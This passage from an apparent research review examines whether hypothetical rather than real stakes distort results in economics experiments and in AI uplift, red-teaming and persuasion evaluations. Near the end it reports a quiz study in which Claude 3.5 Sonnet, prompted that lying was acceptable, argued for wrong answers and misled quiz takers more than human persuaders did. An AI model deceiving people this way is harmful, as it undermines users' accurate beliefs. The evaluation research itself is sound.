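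Fitzgerald quotes meta-analyses that found hypothetical answers overstate real value by anywhere from 35% to 200%. The lower figure comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60, an overstatement of 160%. People exaggerated modestly in most comparisons, but a few extreme ones raised the mean, including one in which the stated value was 25 times the real one. Much of the apparent disagreement between estimates therefore comes from the choice of average.

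Researchers also disagree about which studies to count. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both hypothetical and real values, and excluded more than half. Among other criteria, they required a study to use the same method to elicit both values. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet included an experiment that used an auction for the real values and an open question for the hypothetical ones. People respond differently to those two formats even when the stakes are the same, so some of the measured bias may have come from the format. Kanya and colleagues (2019) criticize the wider literature for the same problem. Their pooled ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.56 to 2.04.

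Exaggeration also seems to grow with the amount of money. In Murphy and colleagues' statistical model, a stated value of $10 corresponds to a real value of about $10, but a stated value of $32.50 corresponds to a real value of only about half that. This pattern could appear even if the size of the sum had no effect on anyone, because exaggeration itself raises the stated value. Studies whose participants exaggerated a lot will therefore tend to be among those with high stated values.

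Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose between options than when they had to come up with a figure. Students exaggerated more than other adults, but nearly all the students answered in groups, so the group setting may be responsible. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) later examined 131 studies and found that several remedies reduced the bias. One is "cheap talk", a script warning people that others tend to overstate what they would pay. Another is to ask people afterwards how certain they are. A third is to persuade them that their answers may influence a real decision. All three are inexpensive enough to use in a persuasion study that cannot charge receivers real money.

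Some hypothetical values are accurate. Murphy and colleagues mention an experiment by Dickie and others in which people's stated values for pints of strawberries matched what they did when they could actually buy some. But people consistently bid more for hunting permits when the bids were hypothetical than when they were real.

### Gambles, waiting and trick questions

Recent comparisons of risk-taking have mostly found little difference between real and hypothetical payment. Researchers often measure risk-taking with a list of ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one, where the riskier lottery becomes more attractive further down the list. Choosing the safer lottery more often indicates a stronger dislike of risk. In 2021, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that people made about the same number of safe choices with real and hypothetical money. They used an equivalence test,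 in which researchers decide in advance which differences would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out larger ones. A non-significant difference alone could simply mean that a study was too small. In 2023, Hackethal and colleagues also found no significant difference, either in the average number of risky choices or in how much people varied.

Older evidence conflicts with these results. Camerer and Hogarth concluded that people say they would take more risk when little is at stake than they actually take when the stakes rise, and Fitzgerald cites a 2005 experiment by Harrison and colleagues that found a significant bias with a list of this kind. The newer results are good evidence that hypothetical payment works about as well as the modest sums researchers normally pay, but they don't establish how people would gamble with their savings.

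Results on patience are more consistent. In these experiments people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Economists summarise the choices with two numbers: how quickly a reward loses value with each period of delay, and how much extra people value having it immediately. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), Brañas-Garza and colleagues found almost identical averages for both numbers whether or not people received the money, and the hypothetical answers varied no more than the paid ones. A 2022 meta-analysis by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova likewise found no systematic difference between hypothetical and real payment.

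Hypothetical questions about waiting for money may produce less bias than those about buying or donating because neither answer is more flattering. Someone who says she would pay £50 to save a wetland looks generous without spending anything, but few people feel admirable for choosing £20 next month over £15 today.

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures performance on questions with tempting wrong answers, so motivated people might be expected to score higher. A 2019 meta-analysis by Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei found no significant difference in scores between studies that paid for correct answers and studies that didn't. Fitzgerald notes that Yechiam and Zeif disagreed with this conclusion in 2023. Comparisons across studies can mislead because researchers choose whether to pay. Economists pay far more often than psychologists do, so paid and unpaid participants may also differ in what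 they study and what instructions they receive. The Nairobi experiment avoids most of this problem because it randomised the size of the bonus. Scores on this test rose with the larger bonus, which suggests that very large stakes can matter even if ordinary laboratory payments make no visible difference.

### Giving, bargaining and lying

The simplest test of generosity is the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, ran it on Prolific with 1,195 people and a pot of £1. They paid one group real money, gave another a one-in-ten chance of payment, and told the third group that the money was hypothetical. All three groups gave away about 42% of the pot on average.

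A repeat of the experiment with £5 and 308 people did find a difference. Participants with hypothetical money gave away 41.1%, while those with real money gave 31.4%. Those with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4%, about the same as the hypothetical group. They may have thought their expected stake of 50 pence was too small to matter. A persuasion study that pays out a small donation for one participant in ten might therefore get much the same answers as a study that pays nothing.

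Brañas-Garza and colleagues ran the £1 version in 2021 and the £5 version in 2025, rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other. The £5 participants were older and did not do the two other tasks that had come before the £1 game. The researchers point out that the hypothetical and lottery groups behaved much the same in both years, which makes the size of the pot the most likely explanation. In other experiments, people also kept a larger share as the sum grew. In a €5 experiment that Fitzgerald reanalysed, people gave about nine percentage points more when the money was hypothetical.

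Answers also varied less when the money was imaginary, because more people chose an even split. This is the opposite of what economists usually expect, but people can be drawn to the respectable answer when it costs them no money. Low variation in a hypothetical study therefore doesn't prove that participants took it seriously.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues then had another 299 people read one of three versions of the instructions for an unpaid game, and asked them how likely they thought it was that anyone would receive real money.

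| Wording | Average chance they gave to real payment | Share who expected no payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" making the decision | 40% | 10% |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% |
| The money "is not real" | 10% | 70% |

Inattention does not explain the confusion, since 295 of the 299 people passed an attention check. Only 18 people felt certain of being paid. They gave less, as would be expected with real money, but the difference was not statistically significant.

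Every finding of "no difference" is harder to interpret because people in the hypothetical group may have suspected that they might be paid. If most of them did, the experiment compared real stakes with uncertain ones, and it may have missed a bias that clearer instructions would have revealed. The problem could directly affect the research on patience, because the published version of the patience paper draws on the same 2021 session as the £1 dictator game.

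Camerer and Hogarth list five sets of bargaining experiments in which higher stakes made no substantial difference to average behaviour. They suggest that an offer depends on how selfish someone is and how well she understands her bargaining position, and that more money does not change either very much. Because the other side can refuse, even a person who would like to keep everything has to make an offer that the other side will accept. In a dictator game the other side cannot refuse, so only her conscience limits what she keeps, and the cost of being generous has more influence.

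Larger sums also seem to have little effect on lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, pooled 90 experiments in which people privately saw a random result, such as a die roll, and could earn more by misreporting it. On average people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the payment barely changed this. Human persuaders may be similarly reluctant when researchers ask them to defend a wrong answer. If so, a bigger bonus may not make them much more willing to deceive, although it could still lead them to argue harder.

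### Why choices shift more often than performance

Fitzgerald reviewed the 36 of Camerer and Hogarth's 74 experiments that compared hypothetical with real stakes. In 26 of them (72%), hypothetical stakes shifted the central tendency (such as the mean or median) of at least one outcome. This seems to conflict with Camerer and Hogarth's summary that the most common result was no change in average performance.

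The two counts measure different things. Camerer and Hogarth's tally of performance includes many experiments that compared a small payment with a larger one, and paying something instead of nothing tends to matter more than raising the payment. Fitzgerald also counted shifts in any direction, including changes in choices with no better or worse answer, such as how much to give a stranger.

Counting "at least one outcome" also makes a positive result more likely. If a study measures five unrelated outcomes and each has a 5% chance of showing a spurious difference, the chance of at least one spurious difference is about 23%. The 72% figure therefore gives good reason to expect that hypothetical stakes change something, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would change the specific result an evaluator cares about.

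Money also affects preferences and performance differently. Agreeing to donate £20 costs nothing in a hypothetical survey, but when the stakes are real the person has to pay, so she may change her answer without thinking any harder. In a performance task, participants already want to answer correctly or attack successfully, so money has to work mainly by increasing their effort, which may not improve their results.

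Effort does seem to depend on the money being real. In *Real incentives really matter*, Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) gave people a task that required actual work, with real payment, hypothetical payment or no payment. People worked a little harder for hypothetical payment than when payment wasn't mentioned, but much less hard than for real money. Making the hypothetical sums far larger did not close the gap. A human persuader asked to imagine a £10,000 prize is therefore unlikely to work as hard as one competing for a real one.

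### Bank customers with their own passwords at risk

Computer security research is a closer parallel to AI evaluation, because participants have something to protect and someone may be trying to trick them. Researchers often ask participants to role-play protecting an invented person's account, so the participants lose nothing if they make a mistake.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested whether role-playing changes how people behave. They recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University, most of them students, and paid each a flat $25. Nineteen played a doctor doing his online banking. Twenty played the same doctor, but their instructions added that he cared about keeping his password safe. The other 28 logged in to their own accounts.

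Everyone completed five small tasks, such as finding the date of the last statement. During the last three, software on the laptop made the bank's site look increasingly suspicious. It first removed the padlock icon and the "https" in the address, which show that a connection is secure. It then removed a personal image that the bank tells customers to look for before typing their password. Finally, it replaced the login page with a full-page warning that someone might be trying to intercept the participant's data. The connection was secure throughout, so the risk was only apparent.

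All 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could verify entered a password after the padlock disappeared. The table shows how many did so after the later clues.

| Group | Personal image missing | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|
| Played the doctor | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Played the security-conscious doctor | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Used their own account | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

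Schechter and colleagues concluded that role-play makes people less vigilant. After the warning, 63% of all role-players entered a password, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. The researchers tested the difference by comparing how many clues people in each group ignored before they stopped. Chance alone would produce a gap in ignored clues as large as the one they found about 4% of the time.

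The most closely matched comparison gives weaker evidence than the pooled result. Among the role-players, only those who played the ordinary doctor received instructions that, like the own-account group's, didn't mention security. The gap between these two groups was 20 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference in behaviour at least as large about 18% of the time. The pooled result reached statistical significance partly because it included the people who played the security-conscious doctor, who surprisingly took the most risks.

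A few doubtful cases could also change the result. Three people in the own-account group said they had entered their passwords after the warning, but the software recorded that they hadn't, so Schechter and colleagues left them out. If the software was right, 32% of that group ignored the warning. The figure rises to 44% if the participants were right, and the gap with the ordinary role-players shrinks to about 12 points. The study is useful evidence that personal risk makes people more careful, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

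Andrew Patrick, in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), argued that even the people using their own accounts behaved less cautiously than they would at home, because they were in a university classroom with a researcher's list of banking tasks, and refusing to log in meant not completing the tasks they had come to do. Three people had declined to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data. Another five said they had forgotten their login details, and Patrick suspected that some of them were making a polite excuse. One commenter, who worked with Dhamija, replied that people often forget passwords and that worrying about privacy does not make someone good at spotting a fake website.

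Patrick suggested hiding the purpose better. For instance, participants could be asked to prepare an investment plan, which would require them to check their bank balance. Hiding the purpose would also suit a persuasion study in which receivers know that the researchers are testing whether a chatbot can change their minds. Receivers may act persuaded to be helpful, and real stakes might not stop them.

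Having more to lose helps people only if they can recognise that something is wrong. When the padlock was missing, every participant entered a password, including all 27 verified participants using their own accounts. The groups clearly differed only when they saw the full-screen warning. Participants always saw the clues in the same order, so the separate effect of each clue is uncertain, but the pattern resembles that of the hard puzzles in Nairobi.

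Role-play makes it easy to compare many variations. Researchers can then test fewer variations on people who don't know they are being deceived, to check whether people behave the same way outside the role-play. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) used both methods. In the role-play, 425 people responded to four kinds of email, each with and without a security warning. The deceptive experiment tested one kind of phishing email on 488 people, again with and without the warning.

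### Which choices resemble those in AI studies

Studies of hypothetical donations and purchases measure what people choose rather than how well they perform a task, so they provide little evidence about whether a human persuader or red teamer would do better with more at stake. Experiments on effort, such as the one by Drobner and colleagues, are more relevant.

What a person must do to resist persuasion depends on what the persuader asks for. A receiver answering quiz questions has to notice that a plausible answer is wrong, which is more like the Cognitive Reflection Test than a choice about how much to give. If a chatbot asks her to donate money or buy a product, the studies of generosity and willingness to pay become relevant, and she will probably agree more readily when the money is imaginary. Imaginary money might also have made her more willing to agree without a chatbot, so a high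 rate of agreement alone is not evidence of persuasion.

The bank study is the best match for scams and requests for private information, where the receiver's main job is to refuse. Lists of gambles and delayed payments are a poor match, even for investment scams. They measure how much risk people will accept when they know the true odds, whereas a fraudster succeeds by misleading people about the odds.

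Nudges, which are small changes to how people see a choice, come closer to everyday persuasion. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) used imaginary versions of five nudges that others had already tested in the field. As the title indicates, people's answers matched the direction of the real change in behaviour but gave only a rough estimate of its size.

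## Why a shift in averages says little about a treatment effect

Most experiments on hypothetical bias compare two averages. Uplift trials and many persuasion experiments instead measure a treatment effect, the change an intervention causes. Fitzgerald argued in a 2024 working paper that evidence about averages cannot show whether stakes change a treatment effect. A revised version appeared in January 2026 in a special issue of *Experimental Economics* on whether paying participants matters.

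### Levels and effects

Fitzgerald separates experiments that measure a level from experiments that measure the effect of an intervention. A researcher who asks what shoppers would pay for a jar of coffee is measuring a level. If she puts a sustainability label on half the jars and asks how much more shoppers would pay for those, she is measuring an effect. Likewise, the share of people who give a chatbot their home address is a level, and the extra share who do so when the chatbot is friendlier is an effect.

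Suppose imaginary money leads everyone to add £2 to their answer. Both groups' averages are then £2 too high, but the researcher still gets the effect of the label right, because the £2 cancels out when she subtracts one average from the other. Her estimate of the effect is wrong only if imaginary money inflates answers about labelled jars by a different amount than answers about unlabelled ones.

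Economists had largely settled on paying participants by the end of the 1950s, when many of their experiments measured levels such as preferences and prices. Tests for hypothetical bias have mostly measured levels since then, although most economic experiments now measure treatment effects.

For an uplift trial, Fitzgerald's model looks like this:

*Y* = *α* + *β* × *D* + *δ* × *S* + *γ* × *D* × *S* + *ε*

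*Y* is 1 if a participant succeeds and 0 if she fails. *D* is 1 if she has an AI model, *S* is 1 if her stakes are hypothetical, and *ε* covers everything else. The equation gives the success rate in each of the four groups.

| | Real stakes | Hypothetical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | *α* | *α* + *δ* |
| With AI | *α* + *β* | *α* + *β* + *δ* + *γ* |
| Uplift | *β* | *β* + *γ* |

The interaction, *γ*, is the amount by which hypothetical stakes change the uplift. If *γ* is zero, the trial gives the right uplift however much the stakes change the success rates. Unlike in the equation for the mug experiment, *δ* is now the shift only among people without AI.

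The usual test for hypothetical bias ignores *D* and compares everyone with real stakes to everyone with hypothetical ones. It therefore estimates

*δ* + *γ* × E[*D*]

where E[*D*] is the share of participants with AI. Many bias experiments contain no intervention at all, so they estimate only the equivalent of *δ*. In either case the researcher has one number and cannot work out *γ* from it. If *δ* happens to equal −*γ* × E[*D*], the average does not move at all, however large the interaction is. With half the participants using AI, the average shift equals the interaction only if *γ* is exactly twice *δ*, which would be a coincidence.

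### Three invented uplift trials

The following trials are invented. In each, half the participants have an AI model.

| Trial | Success with real stakes (without AI, with AI) | Success with hypothetical stakes (without AI, with AI) | Shift in average success | Uplift with real stakes | Uplift with hypothetical stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 30% | 18%, 22% | None | 20 points | 4 points |
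| B | 10%, 30% | 20%, 40% | +10 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| C | 5%, 10% | 10%, 20% | +7.5 points | 5 points | 10 points |

In trial A, 20% of participants succeed whether the stakes are real or hypothetical, so the usual test finds no bias. But *δ* is 8 points and *γ* is −16, so an evaluator using hypothetical stakes would miss four-fifths of the uplift. This could happen if a real prize makes people without AI so nervous that they do worse, while people with AI check the model's advice carefully only when there is a prize.

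In Trial B, by contrast, average success rises by ten points. A reviewer might reject the study as biased for that reason, but *γ* is zero and the uplift is correct. Swapping the two kinds of stakes gives the more familiar case, in which people do worse with nothing at stake. Success then falls by ten points in both groups, and the uplift is still correct.

In trial C, whether the stakes matter depends on how the evaluator measures uplift. People with AI are twice as likely to succeed as people without it under either kind of stakes, but the difference between their success rates doubles, from 5 percentage points to 10. If 1,000 people attempted the task, AI would add 50 successes according to one version of the trial and 100 according to the other. An evaluator who wants to know how many more people could do something dangerous needs the difference.

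Trial B has the same ambiguity, since the difference stays at 20 points while the ratio falls from 3 to 2. Many analysts use a third measure, the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with AI by the odds without it. In trial C it rises slightly, from 2.11 to 2.25. Researchers who don't choose a measure before the trial can later pick whichever one supports the conclusion they want.

The argument also applies to comparisons between groups that researchers did not assign. Fitzgerald's example is a study that used imaginary gambles to compare the risk-taking of physicians and students. The study justified this by citing evidence that average risk-taking is the same with real money. But if imaginary money makes students bolder and leaves physicians unchanged, it distorts the gap between them. A comparison of expert and novice red teamers could be distorted in the same way.

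A shift in one average is informative about the treatment effect when the stakes can affect only one side of the comparison. Suppose an experiment compares an AI persuader (*D* = 1) with human persuaders (*D* = 0) and varies only what the persuaders can earn. Pay doesn't affect the model's results, so *δ* + *γ* must be zero. If low stakes reduce the humans' success by five points, they increase the model's measured advantage by exactly five points. When the stakes are for the receivers, a shift in one average isn't enough, because those stakes can change how people respond to both persuaders.

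### What Fitzgerald's re-analyses found

To see how far the two measures diverge in practice, Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else.

The first was a dictator game by Ceccato and colleagues (2018), in which people divided €5 between an envelope for themselves and one for a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope, so they had to give it away, or in the stranger's, so they had to take it. In the second, by Fang and colleagues (2021), people decided whether to buy yogurt, either in a virtual-reality supermarket or from ordinary pictures and labels. The third was the anchoring task from the Nairobi experiment, where the intervention was an irrelevant number that students saw before making an estimate. Fitzgerald left out the students with the very large bonus.

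Fitzgerald's working paper gives the estimates below. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

| Experiment | Shift in the average with hypothetical stakes | Change in the treatment effect with hypothetical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game (share given away) | +9.3 points (4.2 to 14.3) | −9.5 points (−19.7 to 0.6) |
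| Yogurt (chance of buying) | +18.2 points (10 to 26) | +4.9 points (−11 to 21) |
| Anchoring (estimate from 0 to 100) | +6.0 points (1.5 to 10.6) | +0.02 points per point of anchor (−0.13 to 0.16) |

The average and the treatment effect moved in opposite directions only in the dictator game. When the money was imaginary, people gave away more, but starting with the money in their own envelope had a less positive effect on how much they gave. The change in the treatment effect falls just short of statistical significance, so the difference in direction may be due to chance.

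In the yogurt experiment, the treatment effect changed by less than a third as much as the average did, but the estimate of that change was so imprecise that the two changes do not differ significantly. The estimate also mixes the effect of the stakes with the effect of photographs, because some people with imaginary money chose from photographs and nobody with real money did.

The anchoring result has the most dramatic contrast, with a change in the effect 99.7% smaller than the shift in the average, but most of that contrast comes from the units, as Fitzgerald acknowledges. The shift is the difference between hypothetical and real stakes, while the effect is for a single point of anchor. If the anchor were 50 points higher, hypothetical stakes would change its effect on answers by about one point, with a plausible range from −6 to +8. The students also always answered the unpaid question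 first, so practice may explain part of the shift in the average.

None of the three interactions is statistically significant. The re-analyses therefore show that an average can shift clearly while the change in an effect remains uncertain, but they don't show that hypothetical stakes distorted any of the effects. They also can't show how often the two measures give different results. Fitzgerald planned to survey the whole literature but gave up because too few researchers had published their data. He found two of the experiments in a pilot search and knew of the third because a former instructor of his had worked on it.

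Fitzgerald makes the same argument about noise. Real stakes may make answers less variable, as economists often say, without making the estimate of the treatment effect more precise. In a small simulated example, answers vary more with hypothetical stakes than with real ones (a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.40), yet the treatment effect has a smaller standard error (0.135 against 0.173). This can happen because the overall spread of answers includes the gap between the treated and untreated groups, while the precision of the effect depends on the spread within each group.

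### Clearer cases of effects that depend on the stakes

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Holt and Laury (2005) on whether people become more cautious as gambles get larger. *Money Talks*, a research poster by Fitzgerald, reports that average caution did not differ significantly between real and imaginary money. The effect of raising the prizes did differ significantly, by enough to change the study's conclusion. Gneezy reports a similar pattern in Holt and Laury's original 2002 experiment, where caution increased as they multiplied real prizes by 20, 50 and 90 but changed little when they multiplied imaginary ones.

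Offering people more money predictably has less effect when the money is imaginary. But Fitzgerald expects imaginary money to strengthen the effect of interventions that change how people think without changing what they earn. His example is making decisions in a foreign language, which may prompt people to think more deliberately. If real money already makes them deliberate, using a foreign language would affect their decisions less. In studies of risk-taking, the effect of using a foreign language was 53% smaller when the money was real.

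However, that figure compares different studies, and Fitzgerald warns that paid and unpaid studies differ in more than the payment. He raises this objection to a 2021 meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, which found that real stakes made no difference to anchoring, but it applies to his own example too. An AI model also changes how people work rather than what they earn, so by his reasoning hypothetical stakes should exaggerate uplift. They could equally hide it if people with little to gain question the model less.

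In a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024), which Fitzgerald cites, donation-based incentives reduced people's stated willingness to be vaccinated but increased actual vaccination. Both effects were statistically significant. Stating a preference and getting vaccinated differ in more than the stakes, since vaccination also takes time and a trip to the clinic. Still, a researcher who measured only stated intentions would have recommended dropping a policy that increased vaccination.

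The closest parallel to persuasion is an experiment on whether information changes people's beliefs. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year, showed them forecasts by Federal Reserve policymakers, and then asked again. One group received a flat fee of $6 in two instalments. The other groups could earn up to $10 for the accuracy of their first prediction, their second, or one of the two chosen at random. The researchers set the bonuses so that the groups differed in what their pay depended on but could all expect to earn about the same.

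The bonus lowered the average initial forecast from 6.1% to 2.7%, closer to what professionals expected. It also roughly tripled the learning rate, which measures how far people move towards new information. A weakness of the design as a test of Fitzgerald's interaction is that everyone saw the official forecasts, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. The result still suggests that a study paying a flat fee could greatly underestimate how much people learn from a credible source. A bonus wouldn't necessarily make people easier to mislead, since someone paid for accuracy also has a reason to reject a bad argument.

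### Why testing for an interaction takes so many people

Researchers could avoid the guesswork by randomly assigning both AI access and stakes, which creates four groups. Such a trial needs far more participants than one that measures uplift alone. Gelman (2018) derives this result in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

Suppose that *N* people take part, that half have AI, and that results within each group have a standard deviation of *σ*. The uplift is the difference between two averages, each from *N*/2 people. Its standard error is

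√(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*

To estimate the interaction, researchers calculate the uplift separately for each kind of stakes and subtract one from the other. They now need four averages, each from only *N*/4 people, and the chance errors of all four add up:

√(4 × *σ*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*

With the same number of participants, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the uplift. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. If a study needs *N* participants to detect the uplift, it needs 4*N* to detect an interaction of the same size as reliably. For an interaction half that size, the standard error must be halved again, which takes 16*N* participants.

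The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman stressed in his 2023 explanation. If the average uplift is 20 points, an interaction half that size means uplifts of 15 and 25 points under the two kinds of stakes. Detecting a difference between uplifts of 10 and 30 points would take four times the sample needed to detect the average uplift, and detecting one between 0 and 40 would take no more people than the average uplift does. The factor also depends on the baseline. Fitzgerald's working paper gives 8*N* for a half-size interaction, which is right if the baseline is the uplift under real stakes, estimated less precisely from only half of the four-group trial. 16*N* is the relevant number for an evaluator deciding whether to expand an ordinary two-group trial.

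In the Trial A example, a two-group trial needs about 118 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift in success from 10% to 30%. A four-group trial would need about 760 people to have the same chance of detecting that hypothetical stakes cut this uplift from 20 points to 4. If they cut it only to 10 points, by lowering success with AI from 30% to 20%, the trial would need more than 1,700. The laboratory trial of AI help in biology described earlier had 153 participants.

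Adding a stakes condition to a trial of ordinary size is therefore a poor way to test whether stakes change the treatment effect. If the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the uplift, it has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction between stakes and treatment that is half as large, so a non-significant interaction is almost uninformative. When the trial does detect an interaction of that size, the estimate will on average be more than three times too big.

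Testing each uplift separately also doesn't show whether the stakes change the uplift. Suppose that uplift is 20 points with real stakes and 12 with hypothetical ones, each with a standard error of 8. Only the uplift with real stakes is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 8 points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily produce it.

A practical reason to use real stakes is that doing so can cost less than testing whether they are necessary. Suppose each participant costs $50 to recruit. Expanding the trial from 118 people to 760 to run that test would cost an extra $32,100 before any bonuses, while paying the original 118 people an average bonus of $100 would cost $11,800.

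### Whether real stakes should remain the rule

Fitzgerald concludes that economists should keep requiring real stakes before they trust a treatment effect. He is responding to a trend toward accepting hypothetical stakes. The *Experimental Economics* call for papers had cited a meta-analysis of patience as evidence that paying participants may not always matter. By June 2025, 46 articles had cited at least one of two studies that found no significant average bias from hypothetical stakes in risk-taking or patience, and 15 of those articles used the studies to justify relying only on hypothetical choices.

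Fitzgerald's criticism of those 15 articles is sound if they report treatment effects. His case for keeping the rule is weaker. If a shift in averages is weak evidence about treatment effects, then the many studies that found large average biases don't show that hypothetical stakes distort effects either. Fitzgerald argues that researchers should assume incentives matter here because they usually do. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that incentives do matter here.

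The 2024 working paper called average bias "irrelevant" to treatment effects, while the published article says only that it is not fully informative. The later wording is more accurate, because if stakes barely change the results in any group studied, including groups that received the intervention, a large interaction between stakes and the intervention becomes less likely.

Fitzgerald would also accept paying only some participants, or for only some choices, provided that researchers say so in advance. He admits that most studies of this compromise also measured only averages, but he recommends it anyway because it is cheaper. But the £5 dictator game suggests that a small chance of payment may count as real stakes under his rule and still feel hypothetical to participants.

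Gneezy argues that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so hypothetical stakes may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether something increases or decreases a behaviour. The vaccination study is a counterexample. And a dangerous-capability evaluation usually needs to measure the size of the effect, because a developer might take very different precautions for an uplift of 4 points than for one of 20.

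Fitzgerald's equations work for any two levels of stakes, including a small real bonus and a large one. A trial that pays a $5 bonus therefore satisfies his rule, but nobody knows whether the uplift would be the same for someone with $50,000 to gain. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stakes on the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles contradict the standard theory of rational choice. The contradictions became more common as the real stakes rose, and people's choices with imagined high stakes predicted their choices with real high stakes better than their choices with small real payments did. A persuasion researcher who cannot put receivers' savings at risk might therefore learn more by asking them to imagine a large loss than by letting them lose £1. Imagined stakes would probably fail in a red-team exercise or an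 uplift trial, because participants have to work, and Drobner and colleagues found that imaginary pay produces much less effort than real pay.

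## Paying human persuaders to make a fair comparison with AI

When a chatbot changes more minds than human persuaders do, a sceptic can object that the humans were bored crowdworkers with no reason to try. This is a serious objection because pay affects only the humans' effort, so low motivation among them would inflate the model's lead.

But low motivation can explain an AI's lead only if the humans were holding back and would have persuaded more people by trying harder. The students in Nairobi worked much longer for a huge bonus and barely improved, so we can't assume that more effort would have helped. Researchers have tried to answer the sceptic by paying persuaders for success, testing chatbots against real campaign advertisements and recruiting experts.

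### A quiz with prizes on both sides

In their quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues offered bonuses to both the persuaders and the quiz takers. Each of the ten questions had two answers. Some were true-or-false trivia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or "The Ballet of the Swan". The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The software chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

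| | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Answered correctly when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Answered correctly when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

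The first two rows score forecasts against the recent trend, which was the only information the persuaders had, and the last two score them against what happened.

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers were 15.1 points less accurate than people who took the quiz alone. Human persuaders reduced accuracy by about half as much, 7.8 points. People working alone could move on after 20 seconds instead of two minutes and had about twice the chance of winning a bonus. These differences make the comparison with them a little uncertain, but they don't affect the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders.

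Claude's lead was 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong answer and 3.5 when it argued for the right one. One reason is that many questions were so easy that a truthful persuader had little to add. When Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right on their own, the truthful lead fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the lead in deception stayed at almost 10 points. Some human persuaders may also have disliked lying, whereas Claude was told in its prompt that lying was fine because its partner had agreed to play a game. If the die-roll experiments are a guide, a larger bonus would not have made people much more willing to lie.

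Overall, quiz takers gave the answer Claude wanted 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. Someone who ignored every message would have given the persuader's answer about half the time, because the persuader argued for the right answer on half the questions and a wrong one on the other half. The humans therefore raised that rate by about 10 points and Claude by about 17.5. Higher pay would have had to increase the humans' influence by about three-quarters to match Claude's. In the memory experiment with auditing students, a bonus raised recall by 22%. Persuasion is a very different task, but the comparison suggests that pay would have needed an unusually large effect to erase Claude's lead.

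The design's weak point is that only the best 50 of the 354 persuaders won a bonus, so those who expected to finish in the middle had little to gain from one more success. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) used a more direct scheme. Human persuaders competing with OpenAI's o3 model earned $15 an hour, plus $1 each time they got their partner to choose a particular policy. That bonus equalled four minutes' pay and didn't depend on how well the other persuaders did.

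### Fourteen words against seventy

Human persuaders in the quiz wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Claude's messages were longer, since both sent about the same number per question (2.1 for humans and 2.2 for Claude). The instructions asked for at least two messages per question, so the average human persuader sent little more than the minimum.

Slow typing explains only part of the gap. At an unhurried 30 words a minute, typing 14 words takes less than half a minute, and each question lasted between two and three minutes. Typing 70 words would take two minutes and 20 seconds, leaving almost no time to read the replies, so most people couldn't have matched Claude's output. Many could still have written more than they did, although they needed some of the remaining time to wait for their partner's replies and think of an argument.

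A short message can still take some thought. One persuader, who had to convince a quiz taker that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*, wrote that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. When the quiz taker disagreed, the persuader claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain, and the quiz taker replied "Ok".

Writing more might not have helped much either. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, each extra 100 words a persuader wrote over the whole quiz was associated with about 1.1 points more compliance. At that rate, humans who doubled their total of roughly 140 words would have gained about 1.5 points, a fifth of what they needed to match Claude. The estimate is uncertain, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included other features of the language. It is also only a correlation, and persuaders may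 write more when the quiz taker argues back, which would make long messages look less effective than they are.

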